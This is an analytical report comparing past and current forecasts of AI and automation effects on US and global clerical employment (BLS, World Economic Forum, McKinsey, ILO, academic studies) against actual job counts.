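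In its 2024–34 projections, BLS expected AI to speed up medical secretaries' billing and insurance work, but still projected 4.2 per cent growth in their jobs because an ageing population needs more healthcare. It projected a 5.8 per cent fall for legal secretaries, whose employers have no such growth in demand. In the 2025–35 edition, BLS attributes the decline in data-entry work to AI, mobile data capture and software that reads printed text, according to the trade publication TechInformed. It expects typists to lose work both to machine learning and to colleagues who do their own typing. The shift to colleagues doing their own typing began with personal computers, so the projected decline for typists is only partly a forecast about AI.

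BLS's method limits how much AI can change its job projections. BLS assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace and that everyone who wants a job in the target year will have one, apart from normal turnover, so the size of the labour force largely fixes the total number of jobs. If AI raised productivity equally in all industries, the method would give higher output but the same employment. AI can move jobs from one occupation or industry to another, but BLS says it has no data on which industries would gain more productivity than others, so it makes no adjustment between them. It warns that if technology advances much faster than in the past, its methods "are unlikely to yield reasonable results".

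That warning makes the projections hard to use as evidence about AI. BLS projects a 4.0 per cent fall in office jobs by 2035 on the assumption that AI will change work about as quickly as earlier office technology did, but it does not estimate how likely that is. BLS also advises readers to pay more attention to the direction and relative size of the projected changes than to exact figures. Its record supports this advice for bookkeeping clerks but not for general secretaries.

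*Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the factsheet that accompanied the Bureau of Labor Statistics' new projections, lists office work among the areas where analysts concentrated their changes, along with computing, the arts and media, sales, business and legal services. Some changes removed or weakened earlier adjustments, so an occupation on BLS's list of affected jobs did not necessarily get a gloomier projection.

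The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has also begun to publish *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, separately from its projections. The categories combine five outside measures. Three rate what AI could do in each occupation, and two use records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do. BLS ranks all occupations on each measure, takes each occupation's median rank within each of the two types of measure, and uses a clustering algorithm to sort the occupations into four categories from low to very high exposure. The ratings of what AI could do reflect systems available no later than mid-2023, so they are well behind current AI.

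The exposure categories are not forecasts, and BLS says that very high exposure does not necessarily mean falling employment. It projects a 5 per cent fall in employment for customer service representatives and growth of almost 4 per cent for web developers, although both occupations are in the very high category.

An early comparison suggests that BLS has picked the right occupations. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) followed 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs in total, that BLS had flagged as exposed to AI. Their employment fell by 0.2 per cent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 per cent. Excluding medical secretaries, employment fell by 1.6 per cent, for the second year in a row, according to the Daily Herald's fuller version of the story. Several of these occupations were already shrinking before ChatGPT, so the losses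 are better evidence for BLS's choice of occupations than for AI as the cause.

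## How did the forecasts of employers and consultancies turn out?

Large employers correctly forecast that office work would shrink while BLS was still projecting growth, but they expected the decline to be several times faster than it has been in the United States. Their forecasts come from a survey by the World Economic Forum, the organisation behind the annual Davos meeting, which has published six editions since 2016. The other well-known business forecast came in 2017 from the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey. Its range was so wide that almost any employment record would be consistent with it.

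### From a questionnaire to millions of jobs

The first edition of the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs* (2016) used a survey of 371 companies with 13.5 million employees, conducted in the first half of 2015. The Forum aimed to survey the 100 largest employers in each industry and recruited through its own membership. Nearly half of the respondents were their company's global head of human resources. The Forum asked them to imagine how jobs in their industry would change by 2020, so their answers are opinions about an industry, not hiring plans.

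The Forum then grouped the answers into job families, such as office and administrative work, and worked out an average expected change for each. To get a number of jobs, it multiplied that change by everybody who worked in the family:

$$\Delta J_f = g_f \times \sum_c E_{f,c}$$

where $g_f$ is the change that employers expected in job family $f$ and $E_{f,c}$ is the number of people in that family in country $c$. For office and administrative work, $g_f$ was −4.91 per cent and the sum was 96.9 million people, which gives a loss of 4.76 million jobs.

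The multiplication assumes that every employer will do what the surveyed ones expect. The surveyed companies' combined workforce equalled little more than 1 per cent of the workforce to which the Forum applied their answers. The Forum conceded that multinationals employ a minority of the world's workers, but argued that they act as anchors for smaller firms nearby. That may be true of a car maker's suppliers, but it is a poor reason to apply the answers to a clerk who keeps the books of a plumbing business.

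About a sixth of the companies had 500 staff or fewer, but the Forum chose these for their high growth, so they don't represent ordinary small firms. Firms founded after 2015 could not answer, and informal workers have no head of human resources to answer for them. For the 2025 edition, the World Economic Forum combined employers' answers with data from the International Labour Organization (ILO) and counted only formal jobs, according to the chapter *Jobs outlook*.

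Outsourcing causes a subtler problem because it can make jobs that have moved look like jobs that have disappeared. Suppose a bank with 1,000 clerks hands 300 of their jobs to a small payroll company. The bank truthfully reports a 30 per cent fall, but the payroll company isn't in the survey, so the scaled-up figure includes a loss that wouldn't appear in a national count. In 2016 the Forum expected professional services firms to move more back-office work offshore.

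### The main test: office jobs from 2015 to 2020

In 2016, the World Economic Forum forecast the loss of 7.1 million jobs across all job families, two-thirds of them (4.76 million) office jobs. It expected gains of 2 million jobs elsewhere, leaving a net loss of 5.1 million. These figures need some interpretation before they can be compared with what happened.

The Forum's published job loss matches a fall of 4.91 per cent over the whole of 2015–20, or about 1 per cent a year. The Forum labelled the figure a compound growth rate, which many readers would take to mean a yearly rate, but a fall of 4.91 per cent a year would have removed 21.6 million office jobs in five years. The Forum also wrote that office functions were at risk of being "decimated", although it forecast the loss of one office job in twenty.

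The report's geographical coverage is narrower than it looks. *Five Million Jobs by 2020* (2016), the World Economic Forum's announcement of the report, put the economies covered at 65 per cent of the global workforce. That figure includes China's 770 million workers, for whom the Forum had no comparable occupational data. The job families in the report add up to 1.08 billion people, almost exactly the total without China. The Forum gave an outlook for only 12 of its 19 job families, and those 12 contain fewer than half of the 1.08 billion people. Farming, personal care and healthcare practitioners were among the seven without one, so the net loss of 5.1 million was not a forecast of total employment.

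US data allow a rough check. The country had 22.8 million office and administrative jobs in 2014, so a fall of 4.91 per cent would have removed 1.1 million of them by 2020. The group lost about 600,000 jobs from 2014 to 2024, an average of 300,000 every five years. Within the forecast period, the employer survey shows a fall from 22.0 million to 21.8 million between May 2016 and May 2018, roughly half the forecast pace. The decline in clerical work was probably somewhat larger, because the old codes still counted warehouse order fillers in the group.

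The next table shows the average five-year change for the whole group and for some of its occupations. No consistent US counts exist for exactly 2015 and 2020, so the US figures come from a longer period, with the change spread evenly across it.

| Group | Change over five years |
|---|---|
| Employers' forecast for office and administrative jobs, 2015–20 | −4.9% |
| All US office and administrative jobs (2014–24 pace) | −1.3% |
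| US general secretaries (2012–25 pace) | −7.7% |
| US bookkeeping clerks (2012–25 pace) | −6.0% |
| US general office clerks (2012–25 pace) | −5.2% |
| US customer service representatives (2014–24 pace) | +4.4% |

Employers' forecasts were close, though slightly too optimistic, for the three large occupations that most people think of as clerks, but they were wrong about the rest of the group. The Forum reported that customer service roles would become "obsolete" because companies could monitor service quality online. The number of customer service representatives kept growing for most of the following decade.

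Employers also expected employment in healthcare to stay flat, with mobile internet and telemedicine reducing the number of jobs. They did not foresee growth in the industry, which employs the only kind of secretary whose numbers grew.

BLS published its 2014–24 projections at about the same time. At the employers' forecast rate, office jobs would have fallen by 9.6 per cent over ten years. BLS projected a rise of 2.0 per cent, and they actually fell by 2.6 per cent. The employers were right that office jobs would fall, but BLS was closer, missing by 4.6 percentage points compared with the employers' 7.0. The comparison is a little unfair to the employers, who were not forecasting for the United States alone.

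The forecast has less support in other countries, since the group that includes general secretaries, typists and data-entry clerks grew on average across the 21 countries in the OECD's test.

Judging the forecast in its target year, 2020, makes it look better than it should. The pandemic, which none of the employers had foreseen, cut total US employment by 6 per cent that year. If office jobs fell only in line with the total, they fell more in that one year than employers had expected over five.

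The 2016 survey is no evidence that employers foresaw automation by AI, even where their headcount forecasts were about right. Only 7 per cent of respondents rated AI among the top trends for their industry. Those who named geopolitical volatility as a driver expected it to cut office employment by 9.7 per cent, the largest effect of any cause. Climate change came next at 6.7 per cent, ahead of the Internet of Things, big data and cloud computing.

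### The editions of 2018 and 2020

The 2018 edition of the World Economic Forum's Future of Jobs Report covered the years to 2022, and the 2020 edition covered the years to 2025. In both, employers again listed data-entry clerks, bookkeeping clerks and secretaries among the roles they expected to shrink. All three did shrink in the United States over the longer run, so the forecasts got the direction right, but extending the trend of the previous ten years would have given the same result.

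The World Economic Forum wrote in the preface to its *Future of Jobs 2018* that the pace of change had accelerated since its first report. The US clerical figures show no sign of this. Office jobs fell by about half a per cent a year between 2016 and 2018, and the number of full-time data-entry keyers fell more slowly than in the 2000s.

The 2020 edition has the opposite problem from the 2016 one, because its period starts in the pandemic instead of ending there. The household survey's count of full-time data-entry keyers was no lower in 2025 than in 2020, but it was 11 per cent lower than in 2019.

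The pandemic probably affected the answers too. In 2020 employers expected 57 per cent of workers' skills to change or go out of date within five years. According to the World Economic Forum, that was the peak, and the figure fell to 44 per cent in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2025. The question covers skills rather than jobs, but a measure that changes this much in three years partly reflects employers' mood at the time of the survey.

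### Forecasts still running: 2023 and 2025

The 2023 edition made the most pessimistic forecast. About 800 companies with more than 11 million employees took part, and Gulf News reported that they expected 83 million jobs to be lost and 69 million to be created by 2027, a net loss of 2 per cent. Record-keeping and administrative roles accounted for up to 26 million of the expected losses.

The World Economic Forum also wrote that data-entry clerks, secretaries and bookkeeping clerks would together make up over half of the total expected job destruction. Half of 83 million is more than 41 million, but the forecast loss for all record-keeping and administrative work was only 26 million. The claim must therefore refer to a smaller total, probably the subset of roles for which the Forum had enough data, which it warned readers not to treat as comprehensive.

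The World Economic Forum forecast a loss of 26 million clerical jobs by 2027, or 3.9 per cent of the 673 million jobs in its data, and the forecast period has a year to run. US office and administrative jobs fell from 18.5 million in May 2023 to 17.75 million in May 2025, a loss equal to 0.5 per cent of all US jobs in about half the forecast period. At that rate, the US loss would reach about 1 per cent by 2027, a quarter of the forecast. The size of the gap is somewhat uncertain because the Forum counts cashiers as clerical workers and US statistics do not. The Forum's forecast that total employment would shrink looks less accurate, since US employment grew by about 2.5 per cent over those two years.

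For the 2025 edition, more than 1,000 employers gave their expectations for 2025–30. They expected employment to fall by 34 per cent for postal clerks, 31 per cent for bank tellers, 26 per cent for data-entry clerks and 20 per cent for cashiers (Euronews, 2025), and by nearly 20 per cent for accounting, bookkeeping and payroll clerks (CFO Brew, 2025). No count yet covers more than the first months of this period, but the recent US rate of decline shows how much would have to change for these forecasts to come true.

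| Occupation | Employers' forecast, 2025–30 | Yearly fall needed | Recent yearly fall in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | −31% | 7.2% | about 3.8% (2014–25) |
| Data-entry clerks | −26% | 5.8% | 3.6% (2021–25) |
| Bookkeeping clerks | nearly −20% | about 4.4% | 1.2% (2012–25) |

For the employers' forecasts to come true, the number of US bank tellers would have to fall nearly twice as fast as it has in the past, and the number of bookkeeping clerks three to four times as fast. That is possible, given how much AI has improved since employers answered, but it would depart from the past trend. For data-entry keyers, BLS projects almost the same percentage fall as the employers do, but over ten years instead of five.

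Employers attributed only part of the decline to machines. The World Economic Forum listed wider digital access, AI and robots as the main causes, but also cited ageing populations and slower economic growth. The forecast would therefore include clerical jobs lost because a country had fewer workers.

### The 2027 edition

The newest forecast is the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2027*, published on 3 December 2026. The Forum surveyed more than 1,500 employers with over 24 million workers in 55 economies. They expect 217 million new jobs and 128 million displaced ones between 2027 and 2032, a net gain of 89 million, or 6 per cent of present employment.

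Clerical roles again have the largest expected losses. *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs* (Gibson, 2026) lists expected losses of 11 million cashier jobs, 5 million stock-keeping clerk jobs and 5 million administrative assistant jobs. US statistics put administrative assistants and inventory clerks in the office group, but not cashiers. *Will your job survive the next 5 years?* (Pavithran) lists the other declining roles, including bookkeeping and payroll clerks, data-entry clerks, executive assistants, bank tellers and customer service workers.

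The employers expect AI to displace more jobs than any other single cause, but only about 18 million of the 128 million total. They expect it to create slightly more jobs than it displaces, for a net gain of 0.4 million. They attribute the other displacement to trends such as demographic change, trade tensions and the energy transition. Even a correct forecast of clerical losses would therefore be weak evidence of how many AI had caused.

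The employers' plans will also make the forecasts harder to score. According to Gibson, nearly six in ten intend to redesign jobs so that workers do different tasks, and half intend to help workers move from declining to growing roles. US statistics classify workers by their duties, so secretaries whose jobs change enough would no longer be counted as secretaries, and the forecast for them could come true without any dismissals.

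Moving out of clerical work altogether may be harder. The Forum compared the skills of different roles and found that 44 per cent of the roles most similar to a declining role are also declining.

### Were the lists right in order?

The totals vary greatly from one edition to the next, as the next table shows for four of them. It first lists the Forum's figures for jobs displaced and created as percentages of the workforce they cover, which makes the editions easier to compare.

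| Edition | Period | Employers | Displaced | Created | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2015–20 | 371 | 0.7% | 0.2% | −5.1 million |
| 2023 | 2023–27 | about 800 | 12% | 10% | −14 million |
| 2025 | 2025–30 | over 1,000 | about 8% | 14% | +78 million |
| 2027 | 2027–32 | over 1,500 | about 9% | about 15% | +89 million |

The jump between 2016 and 2023 comes mostly from a change of method. In 2016 the Forum added up net changes in broad job families, where growing roles cancel out shrinking ones, and later it worked with individual roles. The switch from a net loss in 2023 to a large net gain in 2025 is harder to explain. The Forum applied employers' answers to about 1.2 billion jobs in 2025, against 673 million in 2023, and the new total covers different workers. Because of these changes in method and coverage, the forecasts can't be read as a trend.

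The lists of declining roles are far more stable. Fortune (2023) listed bank tellers, postal clerks, cashiers and data-entry clerks as the four roles that employers expected to shrink fastest by 2027. Gulf News' *10 jobs that may disappear in the next 5 years* shows the same four at the top of the 2025 edition's list, in a slightly different order. The headline of Human Resources Online's *The fastest-declining job roles by 2032*, about the 2027 edition, still includes bank tellers and cashiers, along with administrative assistants.

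The 2025 list puts four clerical occupations in a sensible order, with bank tellers above data-entry clerks, followed by secretaries and then bookkeeping clerks. US employment in these occupations had been declining at rates that follow the same order, about 3.8 per cent a year for tellers, 3.6 for data-entry keyers, 2.2 for general and executive secretaries together, and 1.2 for bookkeeping clerks. A perfect match among four occupations would occur by chance one time in 24.

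But those rates of decline are from before the forecast period. The match shows that employers in 2025 knew which jobs had been disappearing, and extending past trends would have produced the same list without a survey. Whether employers also know which jobs will disappear next cannot be judged before 2030.

The employers were less accurate about which roles would lose the largest number of jobs, at least for the United States. In 2023 they expected data-entry clerks to be among the three roles with the largest losses worldwide. The US employer survey counted only 154,000 data-entry keyers that year, and the number fell by 27,000 in two years. General secretaries lost about twice as many jobs from 2024 to 2025 alone. The worldwide list may still be right, because data-entry work is more common in some other countries. *Data entry clerks, administrative assistants to see max job losses* (The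 New Indian Express, 2026) reports that employers in India expect their largest losses among data-entry clerks, administrative assistants and human resources staff.

The new entries are the informative part of the 2027 list. Employers expect the number of web developers to fall by 22 per cent by 2032 and the number of software testers by 16 per cent. No earlier decline in web developer jobs pointed to this, and BLS projects that they will grow by almost 4 per cent by 2035. At most one of these forecasts can be right about the direction in the United States, so the web developer forecast is a better test of employers' foresight than another forecast about bank tellers.

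### McKinsey's path to 2030

McKinsey's forecast of December 2017 rests on engineering and economics, not on employers' opinions. Wolters, whose review also covers Frey and Osborne's study, sets out how its researchers went from tasks to jobs:

1. They took about 2,000 tasks from O*NET, covering 800 occupations, and broke each one down into 18 capabilities, such as understanding language, logical reasoning and fine motor skills. An algorithm trained on experts' ratings assigned the capabilities to the tasks. By this measure, existing technology could already do close to 46 per cent of the work in the United States.
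2. They estimated when machines would reach the required level in each capability, from interviews and past progress, and how long a working product would take after that. For the second estimate they used the development times of 100 earlier products.
3. They assumed that firms would buy a product only once it cost less than the worker's wage. Its starting cost was up to 70 per cent of the highest wage paid for that activity in any country, and fell by 5.3 per cent a year for software and 16 per cent for hardware.
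4. They estimated how fast firms would adopt it from the spread of earlier inventions, among them airbags, dishwashers, colour televisions and online flight booking.

The third step explains why the forecast differs so much between countries. Software that initially costs 70 per cent of the top wage is worth buying at once where clerks earn that wage. If wages stand still, it becomes worth buying after about six years where clerks earn half as much, and after about 36 years where they earn a tenth as much.

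For the fourth step the researchers used the Bass model, a standard description of how new products spread:

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = (p + qF)(1 - F)$$

Here $F$ is the share of eventual users who have adopted the product, $p$ is the rate at which firms adopt it on their own initiative, and $q$ measures how much seeing others use it speeds up adoption. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. McKinsey estimated that it takes between 5 and 16 years to reach half of the eventual users.

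The invented ledger clerks spend 60 per cent of their time copying invoices. If affordable software for this had gone on sale in 2016, half of firms would have had it by 2021 on the fast path and by 2032 on the slow one. The software would have removed 30 per cent of the clerks' hours on either path, but eleven years later on the slow one.

McKinsey estimated that automation would eliminate between 10 million and 800 million jobs worldwide between 2016 and 2030, with a midpoint of 400 million. On a global workforce of about 2.9 billion, the range is 0.3 to 28 per cent and the midpoint is 14 per cent. Wolters finds the method "somewhat opaque" and says even the technical appendix is vague about how the algorithm matched tasks to capabilities. Outsiders therefore cannot easily rerun the calculation with better inputs. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, nevertheless used McKinsey's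 automation scores in 2019 to estimate that a quarter of US jobs, about 36 million, were highly exposed to automation.

McKinsey expected data processing and back-office work to be among the most affected, so clerical jobs should be falling faster than the average for all workers. Bookkeeping clerks are the easiest to compare with the forecast, because the employer survey has counts for May 2016 and May 2025. Their number fell by 12 per cent in those nine years. If McKinsey's forecast for all workers is spread evenly over the fourteen years to 2030, its midpoint implies a fall of 9 per cent by 2025 and its upper limit a fall of 19 per cent. If the number of bookkeeping clerks keeps falling at the same pace, it will be about 18 per cent lower in 2030 than in 2016.

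So the decline in bookkeeping jobs is somewhat ahead of the midpoint for work in general, as McKinsey's reasoning implies it should be, and well short of the upper limit. The comparison makes the forecast look a little more accurate than it was, because McKinsey counted work that machines would take over, while headcount also reflects changes in demand for bookkeeping. Adoption is also fastest in the middle of the curve, so spreading the decline evenly over the forecast period probably overstates how much of it McKinsey would have expected by 2025. In 2023 McKinsey revised its forecast for the United States to allow for generative AI, which it had not included in its 2017 adoption curves.

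## How are the forecasts made since ChatGPT faring?

Most forecasts published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 cannot be checked against clerical job counts because they have no target date. The main exception is the McKinsey Global Institute's *Generative AI and the future of work in America* (2023), whose figures imply an 18 per cent fall in US demand for office support by 2030. Office employment has been falling at a little over four-fifths of the pace needed to match that forecast. The number of customer service representatives has gone from growing slowly to falling steeply, while the numbers of secretaries and data-entry keyers have declined at about the same rates as in the years just before ChatGPT's release. Researchers have found weaker hiring in occupations exposed to AI but have not shown that AI is the cause.

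### How a task gets an exposure score

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, set out the rule behind much of the later work. For each task in O*NET, they asked whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes, at a quality that the person receiving the work would accept as equivalent. Each task got one of three labels:

- **E1:** the model alone, through an interface such as ChatGPT, could halve the time.
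- **E2:** the model alone could not, but software built on top of it could.
- **E0:** neither could.

A hypothetical office assistant in a small firm has three tasks from O*NET's lists for secretaries and bookkeeping clerks. The published instructions to raters suggest a label for each task.

1. **Writing up meeting notes and routine letters.** A model can turn rough notes into a finished letter in well under half the time, so this is E1.
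2. **Matching order forms with invoices and recording the details.** ChatGPT alone could not open the firm's order book or post to its ledger. Software that reads the documents, compares them and drafts the entry is easy to imagine, so this is E2.
3. **Greeting visitors and directing them to the right person.** The work happens face to face, so this is E0.

Eloundou and colleagues combined the labels in three ways. With $E_1$ and $E_2$ for the shares of an occupation's tasks that have each label,

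$$\alpha = E_1, \qquad \beta = E_1 + 0.5\,E_2, \qquad \zeta = E_1 + E_2$$

If the three tasks count equally, the office assistant scores 33 per cent on α, 50 per cent on β and 67 per cent on ζ. β gives half weight to tasks that need new software, to allow for the extra investment that software requires.

The method does not record how long each task takes, so none of these figures is the share of the working day that AI would save. If the assistant spends one hour on letters, two on invoices and five at the front desk, halving the time spent on letters and invoices would save an hour and a half, or 19 per cent of the day. If the assistant spends five hours on letters, two on invoices and one at the front desk, it would save 44 per cent, but the exposure scores would be the same.

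The rule also counts some work that older software can already do. Eloundou and colleagues told raters to label booking a restaurant table as E2, although booking services existed, because a model could operate the service for the user. They found that human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4, which they also used as a rater, tended to have trouble with tasks of this kind. Clerical jobs include many such tasks. Bookkeeping clerks, for example, already use accounting software to post and total accounts, so a high score does not show how much more work a language model would remove.

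The raters assumed a model that could take in 2,000 words at a time and had no information about the past year. Current systems have neither limit. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes the scores as a measure of what was technically feasible in early 2023 and warns that people often use them without the original caveats.

### What the forecasts said about clerks

GPT-4 rated correspondence clerks, who answer letters from customers, 95 per cent directly exposed. The human raters gave them no more than 67 per cent, the score of the fifth-highest occupation on their list. GPT-4 also rated legal secretaries 100 per cent exposed on the widest measure, ζ, but it gave the same score to 85 other occupations, including accountants, journalists and climate change policy analysts.

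High exposure in this sense is not limited to clerks. On the human raters' β measure, occupations that typically require a bachelor's degree averaged 47 per cent, and those that require a high-school diploma averaged 20 per cent. If the scores were forecasts of job losses, they would imply greater losses among graduates than among most clerks. Older measures of exposure, together with wages, explained 60 to 72 per cent of the variation in the new scores, and occupations with more routine cognitive work tended to score higher.

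Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond (2023), researchers at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, came closer to a forecast about clerks. In *Generative AI and jobs*, they used GPT-4 to score tasks in occupations around the world for exposure to generative AI. Clerical work was the only broad group they found highly exposed, with 24 per cent of its tasks rated high and another 58 per cent medium. They regarded these figures as an upper bound, and expected the technology to help workers in most occupations more than it replaced them.

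The ILO's 2025 update drew on Polish labour data, surveys of workers and expert reviews. Párraga Pérez (2025) reports in *Generative AI and Jobs* that the update placed a quarter of the world's workers in occupations with some exposure, but only 3.3 per cent in the highest exposure category. Clerical jobs again ranked as the most exposed. In high-income countries, the highest category covers 9.6 per cent of women's jobs and 3.5 per cent of men's, according to eTrade for all.

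The ILO warned that partial automation could make clerical jobs worse, with fewer responsibilities, stagnating wages and less security, even though the jobs were unlikely to disappear entirely (UN News, 2025). US data do not yet show wages stagnating. Between May 2024 and May 2025, the median wage of each kind of secretary rose about as fast as the median for all jobs.

In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, published by the investment bank Goldman Sachs in March 2023, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues (2023) estimated that AI could eventually raise annual global output by 7 per cent. They expected that AI would affect seven in ten US workers but replace only a small share of them (BNN Bloomberg, 2023). They put office and administrative support and legal work among the sectors most at risk of replacement.

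| Forecast | Result for clerical work | Target year |
|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | Correspondence clerks 95% directly exposed; legal secretaries 100% exposed on the widest measure (GPT-4's ratings) | None |
| Goldman Sachs (Hatzius and colleagues) | Among the sectors most at risk of replacement | None |
| ILO, 2023 (Gmyrek and colleagues) | 24% of tasks highly exposed, 58% moderately | None |
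| ILO, 2025 (Párraga Pérez) | The most exposed kind of work | None |
| McKinsey Global Institute | 3.7 million fewer US office support jobs | 2030 |

Goldman Sachs and both ILO studies put office work at or near the top of their rankings. Eloundou and colleagues did not, and their scores do not distinguish AI that helps a worker from AI that replaces one. US office jobs fell by about 4 per cent between May 2023 and May 2025 while total employment grew, which fits the Goldman Sachs and ILO rankings so far. But the office share of employment was falling long before 2022, so this is weak support for the new measures.

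### The forecast with a date

McKinsey's researchers estimated how automation, federal spending on infrastructure and clean energy, ageing, e-commerce and remote work would change demand for each occupation between 2022 and 2030, but did not try to forecast total employment. They projected losses of 1.6 million jobs for clerks and 710,000 for administrative assistants. Fortune (2023) reported the overall projected falls as 18 per cent for office support and 13 per cent for customer service.

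McKinsey's forecast of an 18 per cent fall between 2022 and 2030 works out to about 2.5 per cent a year. In the employer survey, the office and administrative support group shrank by about 2.0 per cent a year between May 2023 and May 2025, a rate that would produce a fall of about 15 per cent over the same eight years. The comparison is rough, because McKinsey counted customer service separately and BLS includes it in the office group. Even so, McKinsey's forecast is much closer to the recent pace than BLS's projection of a 4.0 per cent fall between 2025 and 2035, which is about 0.4 per cent a year.

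The forecast of job losses among administrative assistants looks too high. A loss of 710,000 jobs over eight years averages about 89,000 a year. General secretaries, the largest group of administrative assistants, lost about 54,000 jobs between 2024 and 2025 in the National Employment Matrix, and 31,000 between May 2024 and May 2025 in the employer survey.

The 18 per cent forecast could prove right even if McKinsey misjudged generative AI, because for office support McKinsey also cited older kinds of automation and fewer people coming into offices, and treated the losses of 2019–22 as a guide to the rest of the decade. Allowing for generative AI raised its estimate of the share of working hours that could be automated by 2030 from 21.5 to 29.5 per cent, but the biggest increases were in science and technology, education, the creative professions, business and law, which it expected to keep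 growing.

### The 18 AI-related occupations

In November 2024, BLS published a list of 18 occupations that it had reason to expect AI to affect. Gizmodo's *American Jobs with AI Exposure Really Are Starting to Disappear, Data Show* gives the list in full. Seven are in the office group: the four kinds of secretary, customer service representatives, procurement clerks, and credit authorisers and checkers. The list does not include bookkeeping clerks, data-entry keyers, typists or general office clerks. BLS warned readers not to treat the list as exhaustive and expected AI to improve the prospects of some occupations on it.

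Employment in the 18 occupations fell by 0.2 per cent in the year to May 2025. Excluding medical secretaries, it fell by 1.6 per cent. The Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses in roles exposed to AI* gives the losses for individual occupations.

The 17 occupations have about nine million jobs, so a fall of 1.6 per cent is roughly 145,000 jobs. Customer service representatives account for most of the fall, having lost 130,180 jobs, or 4.8 per cent. General secretaries lost 31,030 (1.8 per cent), and one group of wholesale and manufacturing sales representatives lost 28,670 (2.3 per cent). These three losses add up to about 190,000, so the other 14 occupations together must have gained jobs.

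Credit authorisers, checkers and clerks had the largest percentage fall since May 2022, at 26.2 per cent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that this very small occupation would lose 700 jobs, or 6.2 per cent, between 2024 and 2034, which implies that it had only about 11,000 jobs in 2024. Legal and executive secretaries were not among the three steepest declines.

Leaving out medical secretaries makes sense because healthcare is growing, but it could exaggerate the decline. By these figures, medical secretaries gained about 125,000 jobs in a year, or 15 per cent, and reclassification may account for part of that. If employers reclassified some general secretaries in clinics as medical secretaries, the 1.6 per cent figure counts those workers as losses although they kept their jobs. The 0.2 per cent figure is unaffected, because both occupations are on the list. If some of the new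 medical secretaries previously counted as receptionists, who are not on the list, the 0.2 per cent figure understates the decline. The real change for this group of occupations probably lies between the two figures.

### Young workers

Payroll records give a faster measure than the employer survey. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, which runs the payrolls of about one in six US workers. They sorted occupations by exposure to AI and followed employment by age group, allowing for shocks that hit a whole firm, so that a company cutting staff in every department would not count as evidence about AI.

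They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations had fallen by 16 per cent relative to other occupations, while employment of experienced workers was stable. A relative fall can be much larger than the share of jobs lost. If firms have 100 young workers in exposed occupations and 100 in others, and these numbers change to 90 and 107, the relative fall is 16 per cent, although employment in the exposed occupations fell by only 10 per cent.

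The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and were small or absent where people use it to support their own work. Employers employed fewer young people but changed pay little. The declines remained after leaving out technology firms, or jobs that people can do from home.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of their revised paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report that the gap had grown to 19 per cent. They still found no widespread displacement. The revision has more caveats. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They call the findings early, descriptive indicators and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

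The 19 per cent figure covers young people in all highly exposed occupations, including computer programming, so it is not an estimate for clerks. Young people are also a small part of the clerical workforce. According to the Associated Press, 34 per cent of secretaries and administrative assistants are 55 or older, compared with 23 per cent of all workers. If employers have cut back on hiring young secretaries, the total number of secretaries would fall only as older ones retire. That would look much like the slow decline of the past decade, so a forecaster who watched only the total could miss the change in hiring for several years.

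### Evidence of little effect

The best-known study that found almost no effect comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and in 2024, covering 11 exposed occupations that included office clerks and customer support staff. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours, and estimated the effect of chatbots from differences in whether employers encouraged their use. They found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the 11 occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent.

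Danish workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time on average. Eloundou and colleagues classify a task as exposed if a model could halve the time it takes. A clerk who did half the week's work in half the time would save 25 per cent, about eight times as much. Much of the gap between exposure and employment may exist because workers had not yet achieved the time savings that were possible.

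This study is limited too, because it ends in 2024, when office workers mostly used AI by typing questions to a chatbot, and it mainly compares people who already have jobs. If an employer responds to AI by not filling a vacancy, the comparison leaves out the person who would have got the job.

American studies have produced mixed results. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites Johnston and Makridis, who found, using data up to 2024, that employment had grown in industries more exposed to AI. It also cites Tucker, who found less hiring of early-career workers in exposed industries right after ChatGPT's release, though some of that trend may have started earlier. Neither result is specific to clerks. Both could be true if exposed industries grew while hiring fewer early-career workers.

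Deanna Danger, an executive assistant at Vanderbilt University, described something closer to the Danish result. She told the Associated Press that AI tools now take her meeting notes, so she takes part in the discussion instead. Her note-taking is fully exposed by Eloundou and colleagues' rule. Her case shows why a high score need not mean a lost job, though one case cannot show what employers will do when a vacancy comes up.

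### Vacancies and observed use of AI

Vacancies should respond to AI before headcounts do, since employers can stop hiring more easily than they can dismiss people. Gibson (2026), in *AI and employment*, reports a study by the credit insurer Coface and a French research group, the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs. They compared occupations within the same industry, using vacancies registered with France's public employment service and the third quarter of 2022 as the starting point.

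In France, for every 10 points by which one occupation was more exposed to AI than another, its vacancies had grown 12.4 per cent less by the third quarter of 2026. The equivalent gap was 10.8 per cent in Germany and 10.2 per cent in Sweden. There was no significant relationship before ChatGPT's release, and one appeared in the third quarter of 2023. In the worst-hit fields, vacancies were 20 to 35 per cent below the level predicted from trends in their industries. These fields included accounting and management, the field closest to bookkeeping, but not secretarial work.

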